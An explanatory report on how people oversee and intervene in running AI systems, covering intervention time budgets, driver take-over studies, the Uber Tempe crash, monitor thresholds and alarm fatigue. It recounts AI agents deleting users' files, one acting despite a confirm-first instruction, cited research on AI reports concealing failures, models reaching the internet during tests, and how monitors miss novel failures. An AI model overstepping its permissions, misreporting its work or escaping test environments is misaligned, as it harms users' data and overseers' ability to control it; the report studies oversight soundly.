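# Human intervention in running AI systems: what it takes to respond to an output nobody planned for

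## What it means to intervene in a running AI system

A person intervenes in a running AI system by correcting, stopping or undoing something it has done, either while it is working or soon afterwards. Lawmakers and companies rely on such intervention a good deal. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, observe that many fields now treat human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, but that it fails easily. The hardest case is an output that nobody planned for, because the person has no procedure to follow and must work out what has happened and what to do about it.

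An everyday example comes from autumn 2026, when William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's AI model Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes. He returned from lunch to a message saying that Claude had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year's worth of lecture notes, and had not restored them. It had also found one wrong page citation but had not yet edited anything. Claude asked whether Baude could restore the files from Dropbox, the online storage service, or whether it should try again itself. Baude replied "WTF!!!!" The files were recovered through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

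This small episode contains every step of an intervention. Baude had to notice that something had gone wrong, which he did by reading the message. He had to work out which files were gone and whether a copy survived anywhere. He had to decide whether to restore the files himself or let the system that had just deleted them try again. Then came the restoration and a check of the result, since a restored folder can easily hold an old version of a syllabus or lack a file that nobody has missed yet.

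Baude was lucky mainly in noticing the deletion, which he did because Claude reported it in its message. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which AI systems produced reports that concealed their failures. If Claude had mentioned only the wrong citation, Baude might have learned of the loss days later, when he opened his syllabus.

Claude was working here as an AI agent. Researchers have no agreed definition of that term, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers a usable one: an AI system with tools that let it take actions, like running code or sending messages. Baude could have ignored a wrong page number from a chatbot, but an agent with access to his folders can delete files.

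The operator is the person on duty whose task is to watch an AI system and step in. In a hospital or a control room, somebody assigns that job. With a personal agent, the operator is usually the user, who, as Mitchell and colleagues stress, has to oversee the agent while trying to get something done. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg notes in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, that the AI Act does not require private end-users to conduct oversight.

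An unanticipated output is any text, decision or action by an AI system that its operators had prepared no rule, alarm or procedure for. They may still have been able to imagine it. Agents had deleted people's files before, and Baude could have imagined the same happening to him, but he had nothing to alert him when a page-numbering job began removing documents.

Operators may let a bad output pass because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among those with long experience.

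### Where the person can stand

A person can intervene before an agent acts, while it acts, or afterward. An approval gate is a point at which the system waits until a person accepts or rejects a proposed action. In early 2026, the default settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, put such a gate before each action. With such a gate, the deletion would have waited for Baude's approval until he finished lunch. But the agent also waits at every harmless step, and people who approve many harmless steps tend to stop reading the requests, a problem known as approval fatigue.

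Live monitoring means watching a system while it runs and being able to interrupt it, without approving each action. People seem to move towards it as they gain experience. Anthropic found that more experienced users of Claude Code more often let it run without approvals, but also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of its turns against 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops). The company reads this as a change of strategy and argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". That is plausible, but these rates don't show whether people interrupted in time or how much they missed. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, which sounds more like ordinary steering than rescue.

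Somebody also has to be watching, and even that may not be enough. In August 2026, the developer Sebastien Guillemot was having Claude test safeguards against accidental deletion when the test's clean-up step began deleting his home directory. He stopped the process but had already lost 700 gigabytes of data and a week's work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. He later recovered most of it from other records.

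Baude was reviewing an action that had already happened. Such a review cannot prevent the harm, so its value depends on how much a person can still undo. In an encouraging finding from Anthropic, only 0.8% of 998,481 sampled agent actions appeared to be irreversible. But Claude classified the actions one at a time, with little information about the surrounding system, and whether a person can reverse a deletion depends largely on arrangements outside the agent. Baude had a copy in Dropbox, but without one the same command would have deleted the files permanently.

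Specialists often use a shorthand for these positions. In Lauber-Rönsberg's account, a human "in the loop" approves the system's output, and a human "on the loop" monitors the process and can intervene. The person at an approval gate is in the loop, the live monitor is on the loop, and the person who reviews afterwards is neither. But usage is loose. Mitchell and colleagues use "human in the loop" for anyone who gives feedback, validates output, makes decisions or labels data, so a company that promises a human in the loop could mean any of these roles.

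### Why nobody can list the outputs in advance

Developers cannot give operators a procedure for every output of an agent, because they cannot foresee every output. The user states a goal and the agent picks the steps, so, as Mitchell and colleagues write, "by design, all possible action sequences and failures cannot be listed". This freedom also gives the agent more room to misread what the user wants, a risk that Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) acknowledges.

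An agent that chooses among 20 possible actions at each of 30 steps can produce 20^30 sequences, or about 10^39. A real agent has far more options, because a single command can contain almost any text. Many sequences are nonsense or differ only in ways that don't matter, so testers don't need to run them all and take a sample instead. But a sample tends to catch the common failures and miss the rare ones. Mitchell and colleagues add that testing multi-step behaviour costs so much more than testing single answers that most organisations deploying agents cannot afford reliable coverage.

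A rare failure may look mundane. In September 2026 a developer told a coding agent to copy his files, repair the copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The eleventh involved a test folder with 614 "junctions", which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another place on the computer, in this case the live originals. When the agent cleaned up the test folder, the deletion followed the junctions and removed 48,218 live files in under two minutes, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. The developer had foreseen the danger to his originals, but not that a clean-up could reach them through the junctions, and a trial on the other ten jobs would not have revealed this.

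Companies with far greater means also encounter failures they did not plan for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, OpenAI observed failures that its existing tests had not captured, and it paused access. It concluded that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", since test conditions never perfectly match those of actual use. This conclusion suits a company that favours releasing models step by step and learning from what goes wrong, but OpenAI was reporting a gap in its own tests, which it had little reason to invent.

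The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities, supports the same view. Systems that behave safely in simple, controlled settings often fail in new and more complex ones. For example, a self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which behave differently. Models can now often tell a test from real use, which makes test results less trustworthy. Mathematical proof does not make up for these limits of testing, because current methods give no strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced AI models comparable to the numerical bounds engineers can put on the failure of a jet engine.

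To some extent, agents do stop and ask when they are out of their depth. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The EDPS nevertheless considers it a mistake to assume that a system will hand over control when it reaches its limits. Many systems cannot reliably assess those limits, and even a system that registers high uncertainty may have no mechanism for passing control to a person. In the case of the junctions, the agent may have had no uncertainty to register, because cleaning out a test folder is routine.

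### Five preconditions for an intervention

Some outputs will get past every test, and a person has to catch them while the system is in use. Gaube and colleagues, whose framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, model oversight as a loop in which people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then monitor the effect of the intervention. The loop can run at several levels. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient is doing real-time oversight. A developer who tracks the system's errors over many patients and retrains it is doing systemic oversight, and a compliance officer enforces the rules and contracts. People at one level may need help from another. Baude, for example, could restore his files, but only Anthropic could change the model.

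The framework requires five things for the loop to work, three for monitoring and two for intervening. Monitoring first requires that information be available in time to be useful. Baude lacked such information, because although the agent's commands may have left traces on his computer, none reached him until the deletion was over.

The operator must also notice the relevant cue. This was easy for Baude because the message mentioned the deletion first. It can be nearly impossible for someone watching the commands themselves. The clean-up that followed the junctions removed about 55,550 files in just over 100 seconds, and the developer wanted about 7,300 of them deleted. To catch the error from the list of deletions, he would have had to distinguish the files he wanted deleted from the rest at roughly 500 files a second.

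Then the operator has to interpret the cue correctly and judge how bad things are. Baude's message described the files as "not restored", which is not the same as lost. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, found this harder in February 2026, when he let another Anthropic agent, Claude Cowork, organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary office files. The agent reported that its script had removed a folder of photographs by mistake, as Landymore recounts in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*. The folder held 15 years of family pictures, which were not in the trash and could not be recovered with the standard tools. The loss looked permanent until Apple's support staff pointed Davidov to an iCloud feature that keeps removed files for 30 days, according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*. If he had assumed the pictures were gone for good, he might have let the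 30 days run out.

To intervene, an overseer must be able to act, which Gaube and colleagues take to include authority, skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation, and coordination with anyone who shares the task. Baude had full authority because the files and the decision were his. Authority is often less clear in organisations. When the researchers tried their framework on a hiring system, they found two formally designated overseers and a risk that neither would take responsibility.

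Finally, the intervention must be feasible, meaning that some available action can still address the risk. By the time Baude sat down again there was nothing left to stop, but he could still restore. Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research for Meta's superintelligence effort, had the opposite problem in February 2026. She had told her agent, OpenClaw, to confirm before acting, and then watched it delete her inbox. She had the information, saw and understood it, and had the right to stop the agent, but she could not do so from her phone. Fortune (2026) quotes her: "I had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb."

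Yue's case shows that four preconditions out of five are not enough. If each held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would hold only about 59% of the time (0.9^5). Independence is a simplification, because an operator who misses the cues will also lack the understanding needed to act. Nobody has measured such rates for the framework. Gaube and colleagues applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics, and found that it helped clarify who was responsible for what. This tested the framework as a checklist, and it is still unknown whether a system that meets all five preconditions prevents more harm. The researchers also acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible where several agents interact.

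Yue's instruction to confirm before acting gave her a formal veto but not an effective one. A formal veto is a right to reject, override or stop that exists in a rule, a job description or an interface. An effective veto is one that the person can use in practice because they have the necessary information, time, authority and working controls.

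## How long an intervention takes and how long there is

A person can use a veto only if there is time for it. The time available is the intervention window, which opens with the system's output and closes when nobody can prevent or undo the harm any longer. The person has to notice the output, understand it, decide what to do and carry out the stop, all within the window:

*time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to carry out ≤ intervention window*

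The time to notice starts when the system produces the output, so it includes any delay before an alarm sounds. The time to understand lasts until the person knows enough to choose a response. The time to decide includes any wait for permission. The time to carry out the response lasts until the system has stopped, which may be some time after somebody presses a button.

Because the four times add up, shortening one of them doesn't help if another is longer than the window. Suppose the window is 60 seconds and the operator needs 90 seconds to reach the only computer that can stop the system. An alarm that cuts the time to notice from 20 seconds to zero still leaves the operator 30 seconds late. Summer Yue was in roughly this position when she ran to her Mac mini. She was already watching her agent delete her inbox, so a better alarm wouldn't have helped. William Baude had the opposite problem.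 He was at lunch, so a stop button couldn't have helped him.

People who guard buildings and run reactors use much the same calculation. The security writer Winn Schwartau expresses it as P > D + R, where the time a protective device holds (P) must exceed the time needed for detection (D) and response (R) combined. In his example, a jewellery shop with an unprotected window detects a break-in after one second and the police take two minutes to respond, so the robbers have 121 seconds. The shop can do little to make the police arrive faster, but it can fit stronger glass to give them more time.

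Nuclear engineers distinguish the time before any cue reaches the operators, the time to diagnose the problem, and the time to work the controls, according to Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents*. For manual actions during a fire, guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, calls for timed demonstrations in which operators carry out the actions as far as possible. A company that relies on a person to stop an AI agent could likewise time that person doing so in a drill.

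The inequality simplifies in two ways. First, people can sometimes stop a system before they understand the problem, which removes the time to understand from the sum, provided that the pause itself does no harm. Second, many harms grow gradually, so a late stop can still prevent some of the damage. The agent that followed the Windows junctions deleted about 480 live files a second. If the developer had stopped it after 30 seconds, he would have lost roughly 14,000 files instead of 48,218, assuming an even pace.

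### Drivers taking back control

Researchers have measured these times most thoroughly in partly automated cars, where the driver has to take over when the automation fails or reaches its limits. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured the time from a take-over request or a critical event on the road until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 measurements, each the average of a group of drivers, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

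Much of that spread reflects how much time the drivers had. The longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, while drivers who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between how quickly drivers can intervene and how quickly they feel they need to. When they have time, drivers check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they take the wheel.

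*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long drivers take to resume control from an automated car when there is no emergency. In a simulator, 26 drivers read a newspaper or monitored the car at 70 mph until it prompted them to take over. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and they were slower and more variable when they had been reading. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton urges designers to allow for this whole range and not just the average. Eriksson adds that a lead time of seven seconds, the figure from some studies of emergencies, could make drivers swerve or brake harshly when there is no need to hurry.

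The slowest driver in that experiment could probably have acted much faster in an emergency, because drivers hurry when they see that they must. But an operator looking at an output nobody planned for often cannot tell at first that it is urgent, and so may respond as slowly as a driver who sees no need to hurry.

Another reason to treat 2.72 seconds as optimistic for unplanned outputs is that they come with no alert of their own. In 486 of the 520 measurements, the car alerted the driver to take over, so the driver didn't have to notice the problem unaided. In comparisons within the same experiment, such an alert shortened take-over time by 0.58 seconds on average. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, a later review of 51 studies, estimates a much larger reduction of 64.7%.

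Practice also shortens the average takeover time, because drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over and most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly. But an operator responding to an unanticipated output is, by definition, seeing it for the first time. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to takeover time.

The average also leaves out drivers who never reacted, and there can be many of them. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. On the other hand, nearly all the studies used simulators, which may have lengthened reaction times because drivers in no danger have less reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues decline to derive a safe time budget from their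 figures, because crashes depend on the rare, very slow responses that an average hides.

Drivers who take over quickly still need time to regain full control. Several of the experiments stopped timing once the driver had turned the steering wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) studied what happened next. They switched off the automation in a motorway simulator, either every six minutes or whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds, and analysed the driving of 37 people. In both cases the drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane, about 13 to 15 times the average take-over time. After about the first ten seconds, they steered more steadily if they had been able to predict the switch.

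Those 35 to 40 seconds may not apply everywhere. In *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, 20 people drove in real rush-hour traffic around San Francisco, and automation had almost no after-effects on their driving. They also took over faster with experience. Poor steering probably matters less in congested traffic than on a motorway at 70 mph.

The gap between intervening and regaining control also matters for AI agents, although nobody has timed it as carefully for them. Sebastien Guillemot stopped the process that was deleting his home directory, but he still had to find out what was missing and rebuild it.

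### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

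| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at 44 mph under automatic control | Looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switches between "vehicle" and "other", discarding her earlier positions at each switch | Still looking down |
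| 3.9 | Leaves a curve, 243 feet from the point of impact | An attentive driver would now have the pedestrian in view |
| 2.6 | The software reclassifies the pedestrian as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| About 2 | Full braking from this moment would just stop the car in time | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | The software predicts that she is partly in its lane and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
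| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Uber's training prepared its operators for pedestrians who cross between crosswalks, and some had encountered them. But the software had no provision for such crossings, and it could not predict the pedestrian's path because it discarded her tracking history whenever it reclassified her.

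To stop the car before impact, the operator had to brake about two seconds beforehand, because the car needed 2.1 seconds to come to rest. From the radar's first detection of the pedestrian, she had 3.5 seconds to notice the pedestrian, understand, decide and get a foot on the brake. From the moment the car left the curve, she had 1.9 seconds. The NTSB considers the curve relevant because drivers in a bend don't usually scan the road beyond their own lane.

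The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had enough time to avoid the crash or soften it. Judging by the take-over studies, it would have been close. The average take-over time of 2.72 seconds fits within the longer window but not the shorter one. A fairer comparison is a driver who is supposed to keep watching the road and faces an urgent situation with no second task and no alert. For that driver, the statistical model in the study by Zhang and colleagues gives an average of roughly 1.8 seconds, and 1.9 were available. Many attentive drivers would have taken longer than average and braked too late to stop completely, though they would have hit her at a lower speed or given her time to get clear.

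The real operator looked up about one second before impact and began to steer about a second later, which is faster than the average take-over. By the time she looked up, she could not have stopped the car even with an instant reaction. She had taken some 4.6 seconds after the first detection to notice, longer than the whole window for intervening. She could respond well enough to an alarm, because nineteen minutes earlier she had taken control within three seconds when the system alerted her that it was disengaging.

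Even an earlier alert would have left the operator little or no time to stop the car before it hit the pedestrian. Uber had designed the second of suppressed braking partly so that the operator could take over during it, and partly because the company feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. But the car gave the operator no signal when that second began. An alert at that point, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have come too late for a full stop. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own collision warning, but Uber's set-up switched it off during automatic driving. In Volvo's simulations, that warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, leaving the operator about 0.4 seconds to start braking in time for a full stop, which hardly anyone can do.

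Volvo's automatic emergency brake, which Uber had also disabled, would have done better. In the simulations it engaged 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. A machine that brakes at once therefore still had time to act when a person who had yet to notice anything had practically none. The time available to intervene depends on which action is needed and how much harm one is prepared to accept.

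The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. That seems fair, since she was watching television, but Uber had also removed the systems that didn't depend on human reaction time and left a single person with a margin of perhaps a tenth of a second. The Straits Times quotes the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame when a complex system fails. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's warning and braking systems switched on, phased out the suppression and put a second operator in the car.

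### What a person can do in seconds, minutes, hours and weeks

Most AI systems leave people more time to intervene than a car does, but emergency braking or automated trading may leave only a fraction of a second, which is too short for a person to act. The fastest group average in the take-over studies was 0.69 seconds, and the people in that group were sitting at the controls and expecting to act. People therefore have to act beforehand, by setting limits and building in automatic stops such as the trading halts on stock exchanges, or afterwards, by repairing the damage. In a few seconds, a person can brake or press a key if they have rehearsed the response, but they don't have time to work out what an unfamiliar output means.

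Within minutes, a person can usually notice a problem and stop the system, but may not fully understand what went wrong. The Straits Times reports that AI has cut the time between finding a military target and striking it from hours to minutes or even seconds, while vastly increasing the number of potential targets. An officer with three minutes can refuse a strike, but will struggle to find out whether the system has confused two buildings. It makes sense to stop an AI agent that is deleting files and investigate afterwards, but this doesn't suit every system. Halting automated insulin delivery, for example, can itself endanger the patient.

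Someone with hours to respond can complete all four steps, including a call to a colleague. Amazon has reportedly required senior engineers to approve AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level staff. But the time available for each output falls as the number of outputs grows. An engineer may nominally have a working day to respond, but with six hours for reviews and 120 changes in the queue, they have three minutes for each.

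Other harms take weeks to show. A hiring system may treat one group of applicants slightly worse than another, or a model may lose accuracy because the world has changed since its training, and no single output will look wrong. People doing what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight look for such problems in aggregate data over days or weeks. Noticing the pattern takes most of the time, and once they have found it, they have time to study it, argue about it and retrain the system. In the hiring case, their intervention protects only future applicants if the jobs that earlier applicants were turned down for have already been filled.

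### Whether agents are too fast to oversee

The case against live human oversight of AI agents starts from their speed. An agent can take many actions in the time a person needs to read about one, and people cannot read and think much faster than they already do. If harm follows as quickly as the actions, the person watching cannot complete the four steps in time to use their veto. The Financial Times column in The Straits Times goes further, warning that "the illusion of human control can be more dangerous than its clear absence". The law may have the same difficulty. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the oversight rules in the EU's AI Act are ill-suited to systems that companies intend to run largely without people.

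Harm often accumulates more slowly than an AI system acts. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude could set a price in moments, but the loss built up over a month as it repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. Anyone who read the accounts once a week could have stepped in while most of the money was still there. But slow losses are easy to miss because no single sale is alarming.

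*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society, proposes a rule for where to concentrate supervision. The need for real-time control grows with the stakes of an agent's actions, how hard they are to reverse, and what the agent's design allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools or keeping a memory between sessions. Scheduling a meeting needs little supervision. Sending money, deleting records and sending messages need more, because the paper classes them as irreversible. Work in a test environment counts as reversible. Under this rule, a person has to keep pace with only a few of the agent's actions.

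If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take about eight irreversible ones, few enough for a person to review. But a person or a piece of software has to identify those eight in advance, and an unanticipated output is especially likely to be misclassified. Anyone sorting actions by reversibility would have approved the clean-up that followed the junctions, because it looked like work in a test folder.

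A backup works whether or not anyone foresaw the deletion. If a deletion takes 100 seconds and the service keeps removed files for 30 days, people have about 26,000 times as long to recover the files as the agent took to delete them. Baude and Nick Davidov both recovered their files from such a copy. The argument that agents act too fast for people to intervene is therefore much weaker for deletions than it looks, provided that the agent cannot delete the backup as well.

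Human response time remains a problem for actions that are both fast and irreversible, such as publishing a confidential document or transferring money to a stranger. A person can stop these only before they happen, so either the agent has to wait or an automated monitor has to act in the person's place. Partnership on AI favours such monitors, though it warns that they can cost about as much to run as the agent does. A monitor that halts the agent by itself may act in time even when only seconds are available. If it only alerts a person, the response also includes the time that person needs to understand, decide and act.

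## Noticing an output that no alarm was written for

A person or automated monitor watching an AI system has to pick out a few harmful outputs from a great many harmless ones. Psychologists and engineers analyse such tasks with signal detection theory, which distinguishes four results. Flagging a harmful output is a hit, and letting it pass is a miss. Flagging a harmless output is a false alarm, and letting it pass is a correct rejection.

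An automated monitor typically scores how suspicious each action looks and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Harmful actions tend to score higher, but the scores overlap, because a harmless clean-up of a folder can look much like a disastrous one. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful actions but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce misses and false alarms at the same time, the developers have to build a monitor that is better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones.

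### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's AI agents take 10,000 actions a day, and 5 of them are harmful. The monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it flags 4.5 harmful actions and about 100 of the 9,995 harmless ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

*4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 99.95) ≈ 0.043*

or about 1 in 23. The monitor judges 99% of harmless actions correctly, and still 96% of its alarms are false, because there are 1,999 harmless actions for every harmful one.

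The company can change this ratio by moving the threshold. The table shows the effect under the usual textbook assumption that the scores of harmful and harmless actions each follow a bell curve of the same width.

| Harmless actions flagged | Harmful actions flagged | Alarms a day | Real alarms | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 70% | 13 | 1 in 4 | 3 every two days |
| 1% | 90% | 104 | 1 in 23 | 1 every two days |
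| 5% | 98% | 505 | 1 in 103 | 1 every eight days |

The right threshold depends on how much harm a miss would do. A company with good backups can probably tolerate missing some deletions, but it may want the lowest threshold for payments to strangers.

False alarms take up the operator's time. At five minutes each, 104 alarms take eight hours and 40 minutes, more than a normal working day. Someone who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 22 times out of 23, so after a few weeks of false alarms an operator may be tempted to do that. Hospital staff know this problem as alarm fatigue. Partnership on AI warns that a poorly calibrated monitor can overwhelm operators as well as miss critical failures, and overwhelmed operators can miss failures too. If a tired operator recognises only half of the real alarms, a monitor that flags 90% of harmful actions leads to only 45% being caught.

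Still, a flagged action has a 1 in 23 chance of being harmful, compared with 1 in 2,000 for an action picked at random, which makes it about 86 times as likely to be harmful. The company could have a second, more careful monitor check the 104 alarms. If that monitor kept 90% of the real alarms and threw out 90% of the false ones, the operator would get about 14 alarms a day, 4 of them real. This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if the same developers built both on the same examples.

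Serious failures may be much rarer than 5 in 10,000. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports on a search for cases where models had reached the open internet during tests. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a monitor would have flagged 4.8 million harmless transcripts in that search. Even at one in a million, it would have flagged 481, or about 120 for every case found.

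### Failures that nobody had imagined

The 90% in the example is a hit rate for harmful actions that somebody has collected and labelled. Developers write alarms for failures they have seen or can imagine, and those alarms may be useless for any others. The agent that deleted 48,218 live files through Windows junctions was cleaning out a test folder at the time. A cautious developer might have set an alarm for any deletion outside that folder. If the alarm checked only the folder named in the command, it would not have gone off, because the command named the test folder and the junctions led the deletion elsewhere.

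A monitor that has learned from examples is more flexible than a fixed rule, since it can also flag actions that resemble past failures. But if a new kind of failure looks like ordinary work, the monitor flags it no more often than ordinary work, which in the example is 1% of the time. If one of the five harmful actions each day were of this kind, the monitor would flag it about once in 100 days. Even if it still caught 90% of the other four, its true hit rate would be 72%. The company might still believe the rate is 90%, because it can count only the misses it finds out about.

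Developers can build a monitor that flags whatever is unusual, without specifying what a failure looks like. This works best where normal activity is repetitive. An agent chooses its own steps and constantly meets new tasks, so much of its harmless work is unusual too and triggers false alarms. The monitor can also miss harmful outputs that look normal.

Companies often write the alarm after the failure. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that, in the tests that prompted Anthropic's search, a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Everyone involved had reason to think the environment was sealed, so nobody was watching for a model to act on the outside world. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a model that sorts actions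 into categories, that the company has since added. When a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This should help a good deal with similar cases.

### Watching without an alarm

When no alarm covers a failure, a person has to notice it, and people are bad at watching for rare events. The psychologist Norman Mackworth showed this in the 1940s, in work prompted by the job of military radar operators. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice its usual distance. After the first half hour they missed noticeably more jumps, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

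Researchers still disagree about why people miss more signals the longer they keep watch. Sustained attention may be tiring, so that people become worse at seeing the signal. People who have seen few signals may also come to expect none and want stronger evidence before they report one. Both probably happen. Rest should help with the first, and more frequent signals with the second.

An operator who watched a third of the 10,000 daily actions during an eight-hour shift would see about 3,300, fewer than two of them harmful. Improving the agent makes the problem worse because harmful actions become even rarer. The Uber operator in Tempe, who was streaming a television show, is an extreme case of someone who stopped paying attention while the system was working.

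### Physicians and an AI that stopped working

People can also examine every output and still fail to notice that a system has broken down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues studied this in an experiment with 48 physicians between October 2023 and May 2024, published as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, November 2026).

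The physicians listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, each with a visual display, and classified each sound as normal or abnormal. An AI system gave a verdict on every recording. The researchers told the physicians that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its verdicts by hand so that its accuracy fell in steps. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the display of a different recording, as a further clue that something was badly wrong.

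The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so the physicians must have overruled it more often than not. But they would have done better without it, because half of them gave unaided judgements, and these did not get significantly worse from block to block.

Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants said without being prompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything about the system had changed, 18 said its reliability had dropped. The other 30 did not, although the system had just been wrong ten times in a row.

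A simple calculation helps explain the early failures to notice. Suppose a physician classifies 80% of the sounds correctly unaided and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. That physician would disagree with the AI on about 2.6 of the first ten recordings, 4.4 of the second ten and 5 of the third. The physician could easily attribute two extra disagreements in ten to chance or to their own mistakes in listening. In the last block, they would disagree with the AI on eight recordings in ten, which is much harder to explain that way.

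In the group that gave an unaided judgement first, physicians' confidence in that judgement fell across the blocks, although its accuracy did not. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. The researchers suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to question their own judgement instead of the system, but they call this finding tentative.

That group was expected to do better because its 24 members had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's verdict and could then revise their answer, a technique known as cognitive forcing. The other 24 saw the verdict first. Judging first did not help overall, and in the last block the judge-first group scored 52%, against 65% for the others. Half the recordings were normal, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. The judge-first physicians had recorded their own answers and then given up many correct ones. Scores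 varied widely within each group, so the gap may be partly chance, but nothing in the results suggests that judging first protected anyone.

Eighteen of the study's 48 "physicians" were final-year medical students, although the researchers found that experience made no difference to the results. The participants judged isolated recordings in a quiet room, with no patient to examine. They all completed the four blocks in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. The researchers also cannot separate the effect of an AI that is always wrong from the effect of the mismatched displays. A real malfunction might be subtler or intermittent, and real physicians work under time pressure, so they may well do worse in practice than the participants did in the experiment.

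An older experiment described by the EDPS points the same way. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but the researchers made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggested category was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% even among very experienced ones.

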